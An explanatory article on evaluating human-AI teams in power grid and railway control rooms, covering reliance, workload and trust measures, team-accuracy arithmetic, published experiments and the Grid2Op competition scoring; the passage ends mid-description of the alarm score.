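# Testing human-AI teams in power grid and railway control rooms

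## Grid and railway control rooms, their AI tools and the measures of team performance

Operators run electricity transmission grids and railways from control rooms, where a few people watch a large network day and night and step in when something goes wrong. For most of these rooms' history, software showed the state of the network, and operators worked out what to do. Network companies and researchers are now adding AI tools that forecast problems and propose or rank remedies. Such software is a decision-support tool if a person still makes the decision.

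A human-AI team consists of the operators, the AI tool, and the interface and procedures that connect them. Passengers and electricity customers depend on the whole team's performance: whether power flows stay within safe limits, how much delay remains after a disruption, how fast the team acts, and whether it recovers from mistakes. Developers usually begin with a standalone test, which runs the model on past or simulated cases with no person taking part. The results do not carry over directly to the control room, because operators can reject good advice and follow bad advice.

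### What grid operators do

Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so generation has to match demand from second to second. A mismatch moves the frequency of the alternating current away from its nominal value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe), and a large deviation can damage generators or cause customers to be disconnected automatically. Operators also keep voltages within a set range and monitor how much power each line and transformer carries. A heavily loaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and it short-circuits if it touches a tree. Operators cannot simply send power down the line they prefer. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), electricity divides among all the available paths based on their impedance, so a change in one place alters flows in many others.

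A contingency is the possible loss of one piece of grid equipment, such as a line or a generator. Under the N-1 criterion, operators must run the grid so that it would survive the worst single contingency at any moment. For example, if two identical parallel lines can each safely carry 100 megawatts, running both at 60 megawatts breaks the rule, because if one trips, the other must carry all 120. This example is simplified, since real grids allow lines a higher rating for short emergencies. After an actual loss, operators must identify the new worst contingency and prepare for it, which they had to do within 30 minutes under the North American rules in force in 2003.

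Congestion is a power flow above what a line or transformer can safely carry. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, include both flows that exceed the limit with all equipment in service and flows that would exceed it under an assumed outage, so operators may have to relieve congestion before any line overheats. Operators can switch lines to reroute power, change the output of power stations, limit some consumption or draw on batteries. Because switching is quick but starting a power station can take hours, Mussi and colleagues use a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. If protection equipment will disconnect an overloaded line at 15:00 and the remedy takes 40 minutes, the last time to decide is 14:20.

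Grid operators' work is closer to engineering than to following a checklist. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the work at the French grid company RTE. Operators used their experience to think of a remedy, tested it by hand in a simulation tool, and repeated this until they found one that worked, all while supervising dozens of screens. Learning a different part of the grid could take months. Much of the work also involves coordinating with field teams, market participants and the control rooms of neighbouring grids, and rules determine in advance who leads when a problem crosses a boundary.

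### What railway controllers do

Railway controllers adjust the timetable throughout the day. When a late train, a defective switch or short-notice maintenance leaves two trains needing the same piece of track at the same time, controllers must decide which goes first, or send one of them by another track or to another platform. In a dense network, each choice affects trains far away and hours later.

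A traffic controller sets routes within one area. A dispatcher resolves conflicts between trains over a longer section, and a network controller replans trains across several areas. Titles and duties vary by country. In *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, Zieger and Richta (2025) call the traffic controller at DB InfraGO, the German infrastructure company, a signal setter. Network Rail in Britain uses the title signaller. The Australian network controller described in Rail Skills Hub's *Network Controller* directs individual train movements and authorises work on the track, which is closer to a traffic controller's duties than the title suggests.

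Because roles are divided, the person who receives AI advice is often unable to carry it out. A DB InfraGO dispatcher who wants to change the order of two trains usually has to telephone the signal setter. Controllers also speak to drivers and, when necessary, to the emergency services. In Britain, according to Skills England's *Potential occupational standard*, control staff have full autonomy over their own area during normal working but sometimes pass a decision upwards when a disruption affects the wider network.

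Bad decisions also have different consequences in the two industries. Railways have interlocking, signalling equipment that blocks conflicting routes, so in normal operation a dispatcher's poor choice mostly causes delays. Grid protection equipment disconnects an overloaded line to protect it, and the power it carried then shifts to other lines.

### What AI tools offer them

Forecasts change operators' work least. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists better forecasts among the uses of machine learning, along with real-time recommendations for when operators must respond quickly. Alarms change the work more because they direct operators' attention. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for an assistant that alerts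 grid operators ahead of time when its confidence in a remedy is low, so that they are not surprised by having to take over.

Other tools propose what to do. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid company TenneT, presents a range of possible actions with evidence for and against each. Its designers hope this will discourage both blind acceptance and blanket rejection. DB InfraGO's assistant gives dispatchers a single recommendation per conflict, for instance that one train should overtake another, which they can accept or decline. Mussi and colleagues describe railway systems, still being explored, that would automatically detect a problem, choose a new plan and carry it out, while supervisors reviewed the results and adjusted priorities or delay thresholds.

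The more of the decision the software makes, the harder its errors are to catch. An operator can check a forecast against the flows on the screen an hour later. A list of options can leave out the best one, and checking a recommendation may take as long as working out the answer from scratch. Marot and colleagues regard over-reliance and loss of skill as among the most damaging risks for control rooms, because operators who rely on persuasive advice may gradually lose the expertise they need when the tool fails.

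Many control rooms are only beginning to adopt AI tools. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) describes dispatchers who rely on experience and a few simple rules, with very limited software support.

### A silent alarm: the blackout of August 2003

Control rooms depended on software long before they used AI, and a failure of ordinary alarm software shows the danger. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the US Midwest and Northeast and Ontario, Canada, an area with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, on the utility FirstEnergy's network. The alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled shortly after 14:14 and issued no more alarms. The system had no alarm for its own failure, and operators normally take an absence of alarms to mean that nothing has changed.

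Two servers failed next, at 14:41 and 14:54. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the first server, saw its processes running and believed they had repaired it. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen. High-voltage lines had begun to fail by then. Operators at AEP, a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy three times between 14:35 and 15:45 about a line that kept tripping. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm for the line's first trip, and they discounted what callers told them because they relied on an outdated picture of the grid. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American reliability council NERC, more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm software. Soon after 16:05 the failures were spreading across the region.

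The software fault was dangerous because operators did not know that their alarms had stopped working. The fault itself did not overload any lines, and most of the control system went on collecting valid measurements. Had the operators known, they could have searched the displays by hand, though slowly, since some screens at times took up to 59 seconds to refresh. A standalone test could have revealed that the program sometimes stalls, but finding out how long a crew goes on assuming that no alarms means no problems requires a test with a crew.

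### Measuring what the team achieves

Measures of team performance fall into two broad groups. Outcome measures describe what happened to the grid or the trains, and how soon. State measures describe people's workload, what they understood and how they felt about the tool. Records of reliance and communication fall between the two because they show what people did but not whether it turned out well.

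Task outcome is the most direct measure of team performance. In a grid trial, researchers can record how often and for how long a flow exceeded its limit, whether the grid stayed N-1 secure, and what the remedies cost. In a railway trial, they usually add up delay. Luck distorts both measures. If a crew spends an hour with the grid unable to survive a line failure, but no line happens to fail, researchers who count only lost supply would miss the crew's worst mistake. Marot and colleagues list judging a decision by its result among the biases of human decision-making. A dispatcher can also improve delay totals by passing trouble to the next area, or to the hour after the trial ends. Zieger and Richta give a worked example in which two neighbouring areas plan separately and a train has a long wait that shared information would have prevented.

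Tests should measure separately how long a team takes to notice a problem, to decide and to act. Shorter times are not always better. Deciding ten minutes sooner may make no difference if the team would have met the deadline anyway, and the quickest way to decide is to accept whatever the tool proposes.

To measure recovery from error, researchers record whether the team noticed a mistake, how long that took, and how long the team then needed to return the network to a safe state. They can collect this data with a wrong-advice trial, a simulator run in which the tool is deliberately set up to give bad advice. Participants who expect a planted error will check the advice more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift, so these trials probably overstate the team's performance.

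### Reliance and communication

Reliance is whether the operator acts on the advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Software logs make reliance easy to count and easy to misread. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right, and suppose that an operator who rejects wrong advice always finds the right action, while one who rejects right advice never does. Two invented operators show the difficulty:

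| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 95 of 95 | 90 of 95 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 95 | 94 |

Operator A accepts all the tool's advice and makes one more correct decision than Operator B. But if one of the five errors would have blacked out a city, Operator B is clearly the better operator. Neither the overall acceptance rate nor overall accuracy shows this. Because a good tool makes few errors, the over-reliance rate here rests on only five cases. This is the main argument for planting wrong advice instead of waiting for it to occur.

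Logs also don't show whether an operator who "accepted" a recommendation was about to do the same thing anyway. Somebody has to establish afterwards which advice was right, and a live network provides no data on what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently. Operators may also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Zieger and Richta report that at DB InfraGO, some recommendations go unused in the busiest periods because carrying them out requires looking up the trains in another system and making a telephone call.

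Researchers measure communication by recording who told whom what, and when. The number of calls alone is a poor measure, since a burst of calls may mean good coordination or general confusion. In August 2003, neighbouring control rooms called FirstEnergy, but its operators failed to use the information properly. Researchers can identify that failure only by comparing the content of each call with the actual state of the grid at that minute.

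### Measuring the operators' state

Workload is the mental demand of a task. Researchers can estimate it from performance or from bodily signals such as heart rate variability, but the usual instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). In the version that NASA documents in its manual, participants rate six things from 0 to 100 after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. They also go through all 15 possible pairs of these factors and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the weighted average

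W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where r is a rating and w its weight. Imagine a dispatcher who gives mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 70 (4), effort 60 (3), performance 40 (2), frustration 30 (1) and physical demand 10 (0). The score is 970 / 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average, the "raw" index, which here is 48. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites work in which the two versions correlate highly, so either may serve to rank conditions within one experiment. Setting a weighted 65 from one study beside a raw 48 from another would be a mistake.

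There is also doubt about what a NASA-TLX workload score measures. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. In the paper's experiment, NASA-TLX and a rival questionnaire showed little sign of measuring the same thing, and little sensitivity to the differences the researchers cared about. The experiment used a human-computer interaction task, not a control room, so the result may not transfer fully, but it is still a reason to distrust a small difference in scores between operators with and without a tool.

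Situation awareness is how well an operator perceives and understands the present state and foresees what comes next. Self-ratings are a limited measure of it because people cannot report what they have failed to notice. FirstEnergy's operators, for example, might well have rated their awareness highly at 15:00. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) instead tests what operators know. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unannounced moment, hides the displays and asks questions with checkable answers, such as which line is the most heavily loaded or which train will reach the junction first. The score is the share of correct answers.

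Freezing a task to question operators interrupts their work, and making them answer from memory may penalise those who know exactly where to look things up. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* lists six problems with freeze-and-ask methods and examines eye movements as an alternative. Because nobody can freeze a live grid, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried brain signals as a substitute in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance, so even a sound awareness score predicts performance only in part.

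Trust is the operator's stated confidence in the tool. In Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, published in 2000, participants mark how far they agree with 25 statements in five groups: perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. According to Aalto University's summary, no full validation had appeared, and the emotional components were the strongest indicators of trust. The latter finding is awkward for a control room because faith and attachment can grow through months of pleasant use and don't show how often the tool is wrong.

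In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) examined 25 studies of control-room decision support in detail. Twelve dealt with trust, but the reviewers judged that researchers seldom measured it rigorously, and some used a single question. Only two of the 25 concerned railways.

Operators' trust in a tool can differ from their reliance on it. An operator may praise a tool in the questionnaire but ignore it under pressure, or distrust it but follow it because there is no time to check. The aim is trust that matches what the tool can do. *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid*, a flyer from PNNL, a US national laboratory with a replica control room for such studies, uses the term "appropriate trust" for trust that limits both misuse and disuse. Because a trust questionnaire doesn't measure the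 tool's reliability, a high score alone doesn't show whether operators trust the tool appropriately or too much.

Low workload is just as ambiguous, because a tool may have taken over tedious searching and left operators free to think, or the operators may have stopped checking. Mussi and colleagues warn that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring, which wears down attention. State measures are useful for explaining outcomes and giving early warning, for example when two crews both keep the grid within limits but one is close to exhaustion. Evidence of safety has to come from outcomes, including those when the tool is wrong.

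### Readiness levels

Engineers rate a product's maturity using technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale from NASA. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. Around the middle of the scale, a prototype works in a laboratory and then in realistic conditions. At level 9, the finished system has worked successfully in real operation. An algorithm can advance through much of this scale before any operator uses it.

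Human readiness levels run in parallel from 1 to 9 and track how ready a system is for the people who will work with it. The US Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published them as a standard in 2021. The lower levels cover research on human capabilities and the requirements that follow from it. The middle levels cover prototype trials, first in simulations of parts of the job and then in high-fidelity simulation. The top levels require tests with representative users in the operational environment and, at level 9, continued monitoring of how people and system perform together in service.

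A gap between the two numbers can show that a tool works but has had little testing with the people who would use it. A dispatching tool that computes good plans from live data every minute, but that only its developers have used, could be at level 6 or 7 for technology and no higher than 3 or 4 for people. Both scales record which kinds of testing a project has completed. Neither sets a pass mark for delay, overloads or missed errors, so a high level doesn't show how well the team did in those tests.

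## Why an accurate model does not make a safe team

A simple formula shows how far a team's accuracy can depart from its model's. Suppose a tool recommends one action for each problem, and the operator either accepts or rejects it. Four numbers then determine how often the team reaches a right decision:

- *a* is the model's accuracy, the share of problems on which its advice is right.
- *h* is the chance that the operator accepts right advice.
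- *q* is the chance that an operator who rejects right advice reaches a right decision anyway.
- *d* is the chance that the operator catches wrong advice and repairs it.

Team accuracy = a[h + (1 − h)q] + (1 − a)d

The first part of the sum covers cases where the advice is right and the operator either accepts it or replaces it with another action that also works. The second part covers cases where the advice is wrong. Testing the model without an operator measures only *a*.

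Imagine operators who accept 95% of right advice (h = 0.95) and who, when they reject it, still find a right action 80% of the time (q = 0.8). The square bracket comes to 0.99. If the model is right 90% of the time and operators catch half of its errors, team accuracy is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.941, or 94.1%.

Developers then raise the model's accuracy to 94%. Operators now seldom see it fail, so they check less and catch only one error in ten:

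0.94 × 0.99 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.937, or 93.7%.

The model's accuracy rose four points in the standalone test, but the team's fell by 0.4 points, and only because *d* dropped steeply. The team would have improved if operators had kept catching more than about 17% of the model's errors. A better model can therefore make a team better or worse, and developers who measure only *a* cannot tell which will happen.

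The second team is also slightly less accurate than its own model, which would have scored 94% on its own. Operators improve on a model only if they correct more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − a)d is larger than a(1 − h)(1 − q). As the model improves, operators have fewer errors to correct and more chances to override right advice with a wrong decision.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how widely team accuracy can vary at a single acceptance rate. When a tool is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, the team is right every time if people reject only wrong advice, but 33.3% of the time if they reject only right advice.

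### Errors that differ in harm

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Suppose both models in the example give dangerous advice 5 times in 1,000 problems, and operators catch dangerous errors at the same rate as harmless ones. On average, 2.5 dangerous errors get past the first team and 4.5 get past the second. If *d* instead falls only to 0.2 with the better model, team accuracy rises from 94.1% to 94.3%, but the team is less safe because 4 dangerous errors get through instead of 2.5. Real operators may catch dangerous errors more often than harmless ones, or less often, so a trial has to measure the two rates separately.

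Safety engineers used similar arithmetic long before current AI. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. Their equation is the formula above written in terms of failure. The reader's chance of missing a cancer is the reader's miss rate when the software succeeds, times how often it succeeds, plus the reader's miss rate when the software fails, times how often it fails.

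Strigini and colleagues first considered testing the reader and the software separately and multiplying their miss rates. If each misses 10% of cancers, and their misses are independent, the pair misses 1%. But if both miss the same faint cancers, the pair could miss as many as 10%. Strigini and colleagues also doubted that a reader performs the same with the software as without it. Both problems could arise on a grid. For example, an outage that no one has seen before may be hard for both the operator and the model.

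Fewer than 1% of screened patients have cancer, so researchers include far more cancer cases in a trial than a clinic would see, which may change how the people reading the images behave. Control-room trials that test how operators respond to wrong advice have the same problem, because they present wrong advice more often than operators would normally see it.

### Do people check a better model less?

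Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, answered their title's question with a mathematical model. In it, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the problem alone. A right decision earns one point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving the problem alone costs a further λ points of effort. A rational person who is right with probability p accepts the advice when the AI's confidence is at least

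p − λ / (1 + β).

For a person who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. If a mistake loses five points instead of one (β = 5), the threshold rises to about 0.92. When the AI's confidence is below the threshold, the person ignores its advice, so its accuracy there doesn't affect the team's score. Developers could therefore improve the score by making the AI more accurate where it is confident, even if it became less accurate elsewhere.

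Bansal and colleagues trained one set of models for accuracy and another for the team's expected score, using two artificial datasets and four real ones that covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On the hospital data, training the simpler type of model for the expected score lowered its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raised the expected score from 0.694 to 0.760. However, the expected score gives credit in proportion to the AI's confidence in the right answer. When the researchers counted only right and wrong decisions, the score on the hospital data fell from 0.800 to 0.765. It fell on all four real datasets, for both types of model.

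The paper shows that making a model more accurate is not the same as making it more useful to a team. On one credit dataset, a team using a model that was right 73% of the time had an expected score of 0.487, while a person ignoring the model would have scored 0.5. The paper does not show that a less accurate model works better in practice, because no people took part and the simulated person applied the threshold perfectly every time.

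In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, and the researcher checked their judgments against the applicants' test scores. Recruiters were randomly assigned a perfect tool, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no tool, and they knew how accurate their tool was. Those with the 75% tool spent longer on each application and followed the advice less often than those with the 85% tool. They also did better on a ten-point scale that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

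Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without a tool, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Recruiters also read different descriptions of the two tools (one had performed "very well", the other "well"), so the wording may have affected them as much as the quality of the advice did. The evidence that people put in less effort with a better tool is stronger than the evidence that they make worse decisions.

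*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose how much work to hand over to AI and how much to check. It finds that a more capable AI does not necessarily raise the quality of the work, because it can lead workers to switch to a routine with less checking. Whether this happens in a given control room has to be measured.

### Three baselines

A team's score means little without something to compare it with. Researchers can test people alone, the AI alone and the team on the same problems, and each comparison answers a different question:

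| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | Does the tool improve on the way people work now? |
| Team against AI alone | Do people improve the tool's advice or spoil it? |
| AI alone against people alone | Which of the two is stronger at this task? |

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "augmentation" for a team that beats people alone and "synergy" for a team that beats both people alone and AI alone. They describe an experiment that shows why the choice of comparison matters. It used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. Both tasks showed augmentation, but only bird identification showed synergy, because the team scored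 4 points below the AI alone on the reviews and 17 points above it on the birds.

When a network company is deciding whether to install a tool, the natural baseline is how operators perform without it, because that is the service customers get today. This baseline has to include the software and colleagues that operators already rely on, or the new tool will look better than it is. The AI-alone baseline matters when the company decides whether operators or the AI should have the final say. Neither baseline is a safety standard, because a team can beat both and still let through too many dangerous errors.

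The test should also score the AI alone, the people alone and the team on the same measure. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, report a study of people recognising objects in road traffic under time pressure. When the AI marked objects first and people checked them, the team was wrong about 20% of the time. When people judged first and the AI then prompted them to reconsider, the team was wrong about 30% of the time. People alone were wrong 15% of the time with a limit of six or eight seconds, but 38% with ten. The 11.3% reported for the AI alone is a standard score for image-detection software, not a share of wrong decisions, so it can't show how far the AI was ahead. A railway test would have the same problem if it scored the tool by its agreement with past dispatchers' decisions and the team by minutes of delay.

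### What experiments on teams have found

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

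That average combines two opposite results. Where people were stronger than the AI, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A second reason follows from the formula. A strong model makes few errors for people to correct and gives plenty of correct advice that they might reject.

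The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better baseline when people chose among fixed options (−0.27). When they created something, such as text or images, teams did better on average (0.19), though chance could explain this. Operators who use a tool that ranks remedies for an overloaded line are choosing among fixed options. Results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online crowdworkers, so −0.23 is not a forecast for trained operators.

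The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people or AI alone, or 0.20 short without the outlying experiments. The agreement with 2024 is reassuring, though it comes from the same three researchers, who personally checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. In 2024, explaining the AI's advice made no detectable difference, but in 2026 explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most researchers still leave out the comparison in which teams tend to do badly.

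Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed 41,809 choices from ten datasets to see what people do when they disagree with an AI. The subjects included skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first judgment, people adopted right advice in only 34% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 80%. Rejecting right advice hurt these teams' results more than accepting wrong advice did.

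Berger and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the person and the AI had judged each case separately and a second person, also without the AI's advice, had settled disagreements. On average, this arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, however, it was about 12 points less accurate, because the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements. A control room whose worst outcomes come from rare wrong advice might well reject this arrangement, which would also require a second qualified person in between a fifth and a half of all cases.

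In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who used a tool to check whether requests for a court judgment met the legal requirements generally outperformed both unassisted people and the tool alone. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the tool's mistakes, and they gained more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice.

When a team performs better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the usual explanation is under-reliance on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two possible causes. People may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or they may judge this well and still choose badly. Records of the AI's past performance could help with the first problem, but they would do little for an operator who knows the AI is usually right and overrides it anyway.

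### The case for less human involvement

If the AI alone beats the team, one reasonable conclusion is that people should step back. Collins draws it from the recruiting experiment, where the better tool would have scored 85% by itself and recruiters' changes brought that down to about 74%. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives some reasons why people interfere. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and they tend to underestimate the AI even after seeing its accuracy figures. The article still argues against removing people, partly because performance could then never exceed the AI's own.

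The argument for letting the tool decide without human approval should be taken seriously in control rooms, where people can easily assume that a final human check always adds safety. It is strongest for narrow, frequent decisions with limited consequences, such as which of two delayed trains should go first at a junction where the interlocking already prevents a collision. If the tool chooses better than the team does, asking a dispatcher to approve every choice adds delay and work for no gain.

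Average accuracy is a weaker reason to hand over decisions when they can cause a blackout. In the invented example, the better model alone makes the right decision 94.0% of the time and the team 93.7%. But wrong advice takes effect in 6.0% of decisions without an operator and 5.4% with one. The team's other errors occur when the operator turns right advice into a wrong decision. Which arrangement is safer depends on which type of error does more harm, and the accuracy figures do not measure that.

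The experiments also cover only tasks that people and AI can each complete alone, because Vaccaro and colleagues needed a separate score for each. Much of a grid operator's work does not fit that description. Even when a tool picks the best remedy for congestion, the operator still has to telephone the neighbouring control room and find out whether a field crew is working on the line.

Companies can also divide a task, giving some parts entirely to the tool and the rest to people. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams which did this tended to do better against both baselines, although the researchers call the finding exploratory. Few experiments had tried it by 2023, and the earlier analysis included only three in which the designers assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to establish a gain.

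### Standalone tests and the cost of testing teams

Standalone tests are still needed. If the model in the example were right only 70% of the time and operators still caught half its errors, team accuracy would drop to 84.3%. Operators would also have to deal with far more wrong advice when they may have little attention to spare. A standalone test can run through thousands of outages overnight, including combinations that no crew will meet in a career. The failures it finds are good cases to use in wrong-advice trials.

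Team tests are slow and expensive by comparison. Researchers must get ethical approval, recruit participants, train them on the tool and run each scenario in real time. Developers may have changed the model before the results are in. People also differ in skill and motivation, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI developers should measure how well people perform with AI. To address the objection that this costs too much, they propose three tiers of testing. Developers would first screen for basic capability with standalone benchmarks, which are quick and cheap. They would then refine the design using substitutes for a full team test, such as AI models that simulate users. Finally, they would test with real participants when a system is approaching deployment or when they need to establish how well teams perform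 in a new field. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest sharing test platforms and crowdsourcing participants to lower the cost.

The tiers are a sensible way to limit expensive trials, since a tool that fails on its own doesn't need to be tested with a crew. However, the paper cites Bansal and colleagues as empirical support for the claim that people struggle to predict complex models, even though that work involved no human participants.

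The middle tier is the hardest to carry over to control rooms. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably understate fatigue, emotion, biased thinking and the variety of real people. All of these affect whether an operator notices bad advice at four in the morning. They would use simulated users only for early screening. Simulated operators could still expose a confusing sequence of alarms or a recommendation that arrives too late to carry out. But how often they catch wrong advice depends on the behaviour their designers gave them or the data they learned from, so that rate can't replace a measured *d*.

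Kulveit and colleagues propose software engineering for a first trial. Developers would fix real faults in open-source programs under four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people and AI working together live, and people and AI taking turns. The outcomes are fairly easy to score, and many developers are available to recruit. Control-room outcomes are harder to score, and operators are harder to recruit. Crowdsourcing cannot supply people who know a particular network, and the company must find cover for every operator who spends a day in the simulator.

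## Testing AI agents in simulators, with and without operators: Grid2Op, Flatland and AI4REALNET

Simulators let researchers test an AI tool in emergencies that nobody could cause on a live network. Much of the research on AI for control rooms uses two open-source simulators, Grid2Op for power grids and Flatland for railways. Researchers built both to train and compare AI agents, programs that choose actions on their own. Most tests in them are therefore standalone tests, the cheap first tier of the scheme that Kulveit and colleagues propose. A European project, AI4REALNET, is now connecting both simulators to an interface for operators.

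### How Grid2Op works

Grid2Op is a simulator from the French grid company RTE. At each time step, an agent receives the state of the grid and chooses an action. The simulator checks that the rules allow the action, calculates the resulting power flows, and returns the new state. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe the version they used for a competition that year. It has five-minute steps and covers a third of the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid with 118 nodes.

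The agent observes the complete state of this grid, including the flow on every line, the consumption and production at every node, and how long each disconnected line has been out. Operators can't count on having complete, current data. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators were working from outdated data. A good result on perfect data therefore doesn't show how well a tool works with missing or stale measurements.

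An agent can change the grid's topology by disconnecting or reconnecting a line, or by changing which pieces of equipment connect to each other inside a substation. These changes are cheap because they only require switching. The agent can also change how much power stations produce, which costs money. In the 2021 version, the agent had more than 70,000 discrete actions to choose from, plus 20 quantities it could vary continuously. Before acting, it could simulate an action's effect on the present state, much as an operator does, but it could not see future demand, future production or the next line failure.

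Several rules imitate physical limits. A line that stays overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnects automatically, which can start a cascade. The agent can reconfigure only one substation per step and must wait before acting on the same equipment again. About once a day, at a random time, a program called the opponent also disconnects a line for two to eight hours. It picks from ten lines and favours heavily loaded ones. It attacks only one line at a time, although planned maintenance can disconnect another.

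A run lasts one simulated week, or 2,016 steps, unless customers at any substation lose their supply, which immediately ends the run in a "game over". This rule makes scoring simple, but it treats a small loss of supply like a regional blackout. Real operators sometimes deliberately disconnect a few customers to save the rest of the grid, and an agent cannot learn to do that if the run stops when it tries.

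### Scoring the power network competitions

RTE and its partners have used Grid2Op for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The basic measure in these competitions is operating cost, the sum of the cost of electricity lost as heat in the lines, the cost of changing power stations' output and, after a blackout, a large charge for the electricity that customers go without. The organisers convert this cost into a score, where higher is better.

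The 2021 edition, which had 100 participants, added an alarm score. Marot and colleagues expected operators to stay in charge of real grids for the foreseeable future, and they wanted agents that could tell an operator when to take over. They tested the agents on 24 one-week scenarios and combined the two scores:

Score = 0.7 × operating cost score + 0.3 × alarm score

| Agent | Operating cost score | Alarm score | Final score |
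|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 59.80 | 51.94 | 57.45 |
| SupremaciaChina | 54.69 | 31.17 | 47.63 |
| maze-rl | 54.18 | 29.61 | 46.81 |
| IndigoSix | 45.57 | 6.17 | 33.75 |
| lujixiang | 42.21 | −5.50 | 27.90 |

The organisers concluded that participants had enough incentive to work on alarms as well as on running the grid. The table only weakly supports that conclusion, because the top five would have finished in the same order on operating cost alone.

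### Warning an imagined operator

An agent could raise an alarm at any step, but when it did, it had to name one of three areas of the grid as the source of the trouble. The alarm changed nothing on the simulated grid. Nobody took over, and the agent carried on until it completed the week or caused a blackout.

The organisers assumed that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes' warning to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm in the last 10 minutes before a blackout came too late to count, and one more than an hour before it was too early. For each scenario, they then awarded points as follows:

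- An agent that completed the week received 100 points.
- An agent that caused a blackout without a valid alarm received −200 points.
- An agent that caused a blackout *m* minutes after a valid alarm received 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F points, where F is 1 if it named the right area and 0.67 if it named the wrong one.

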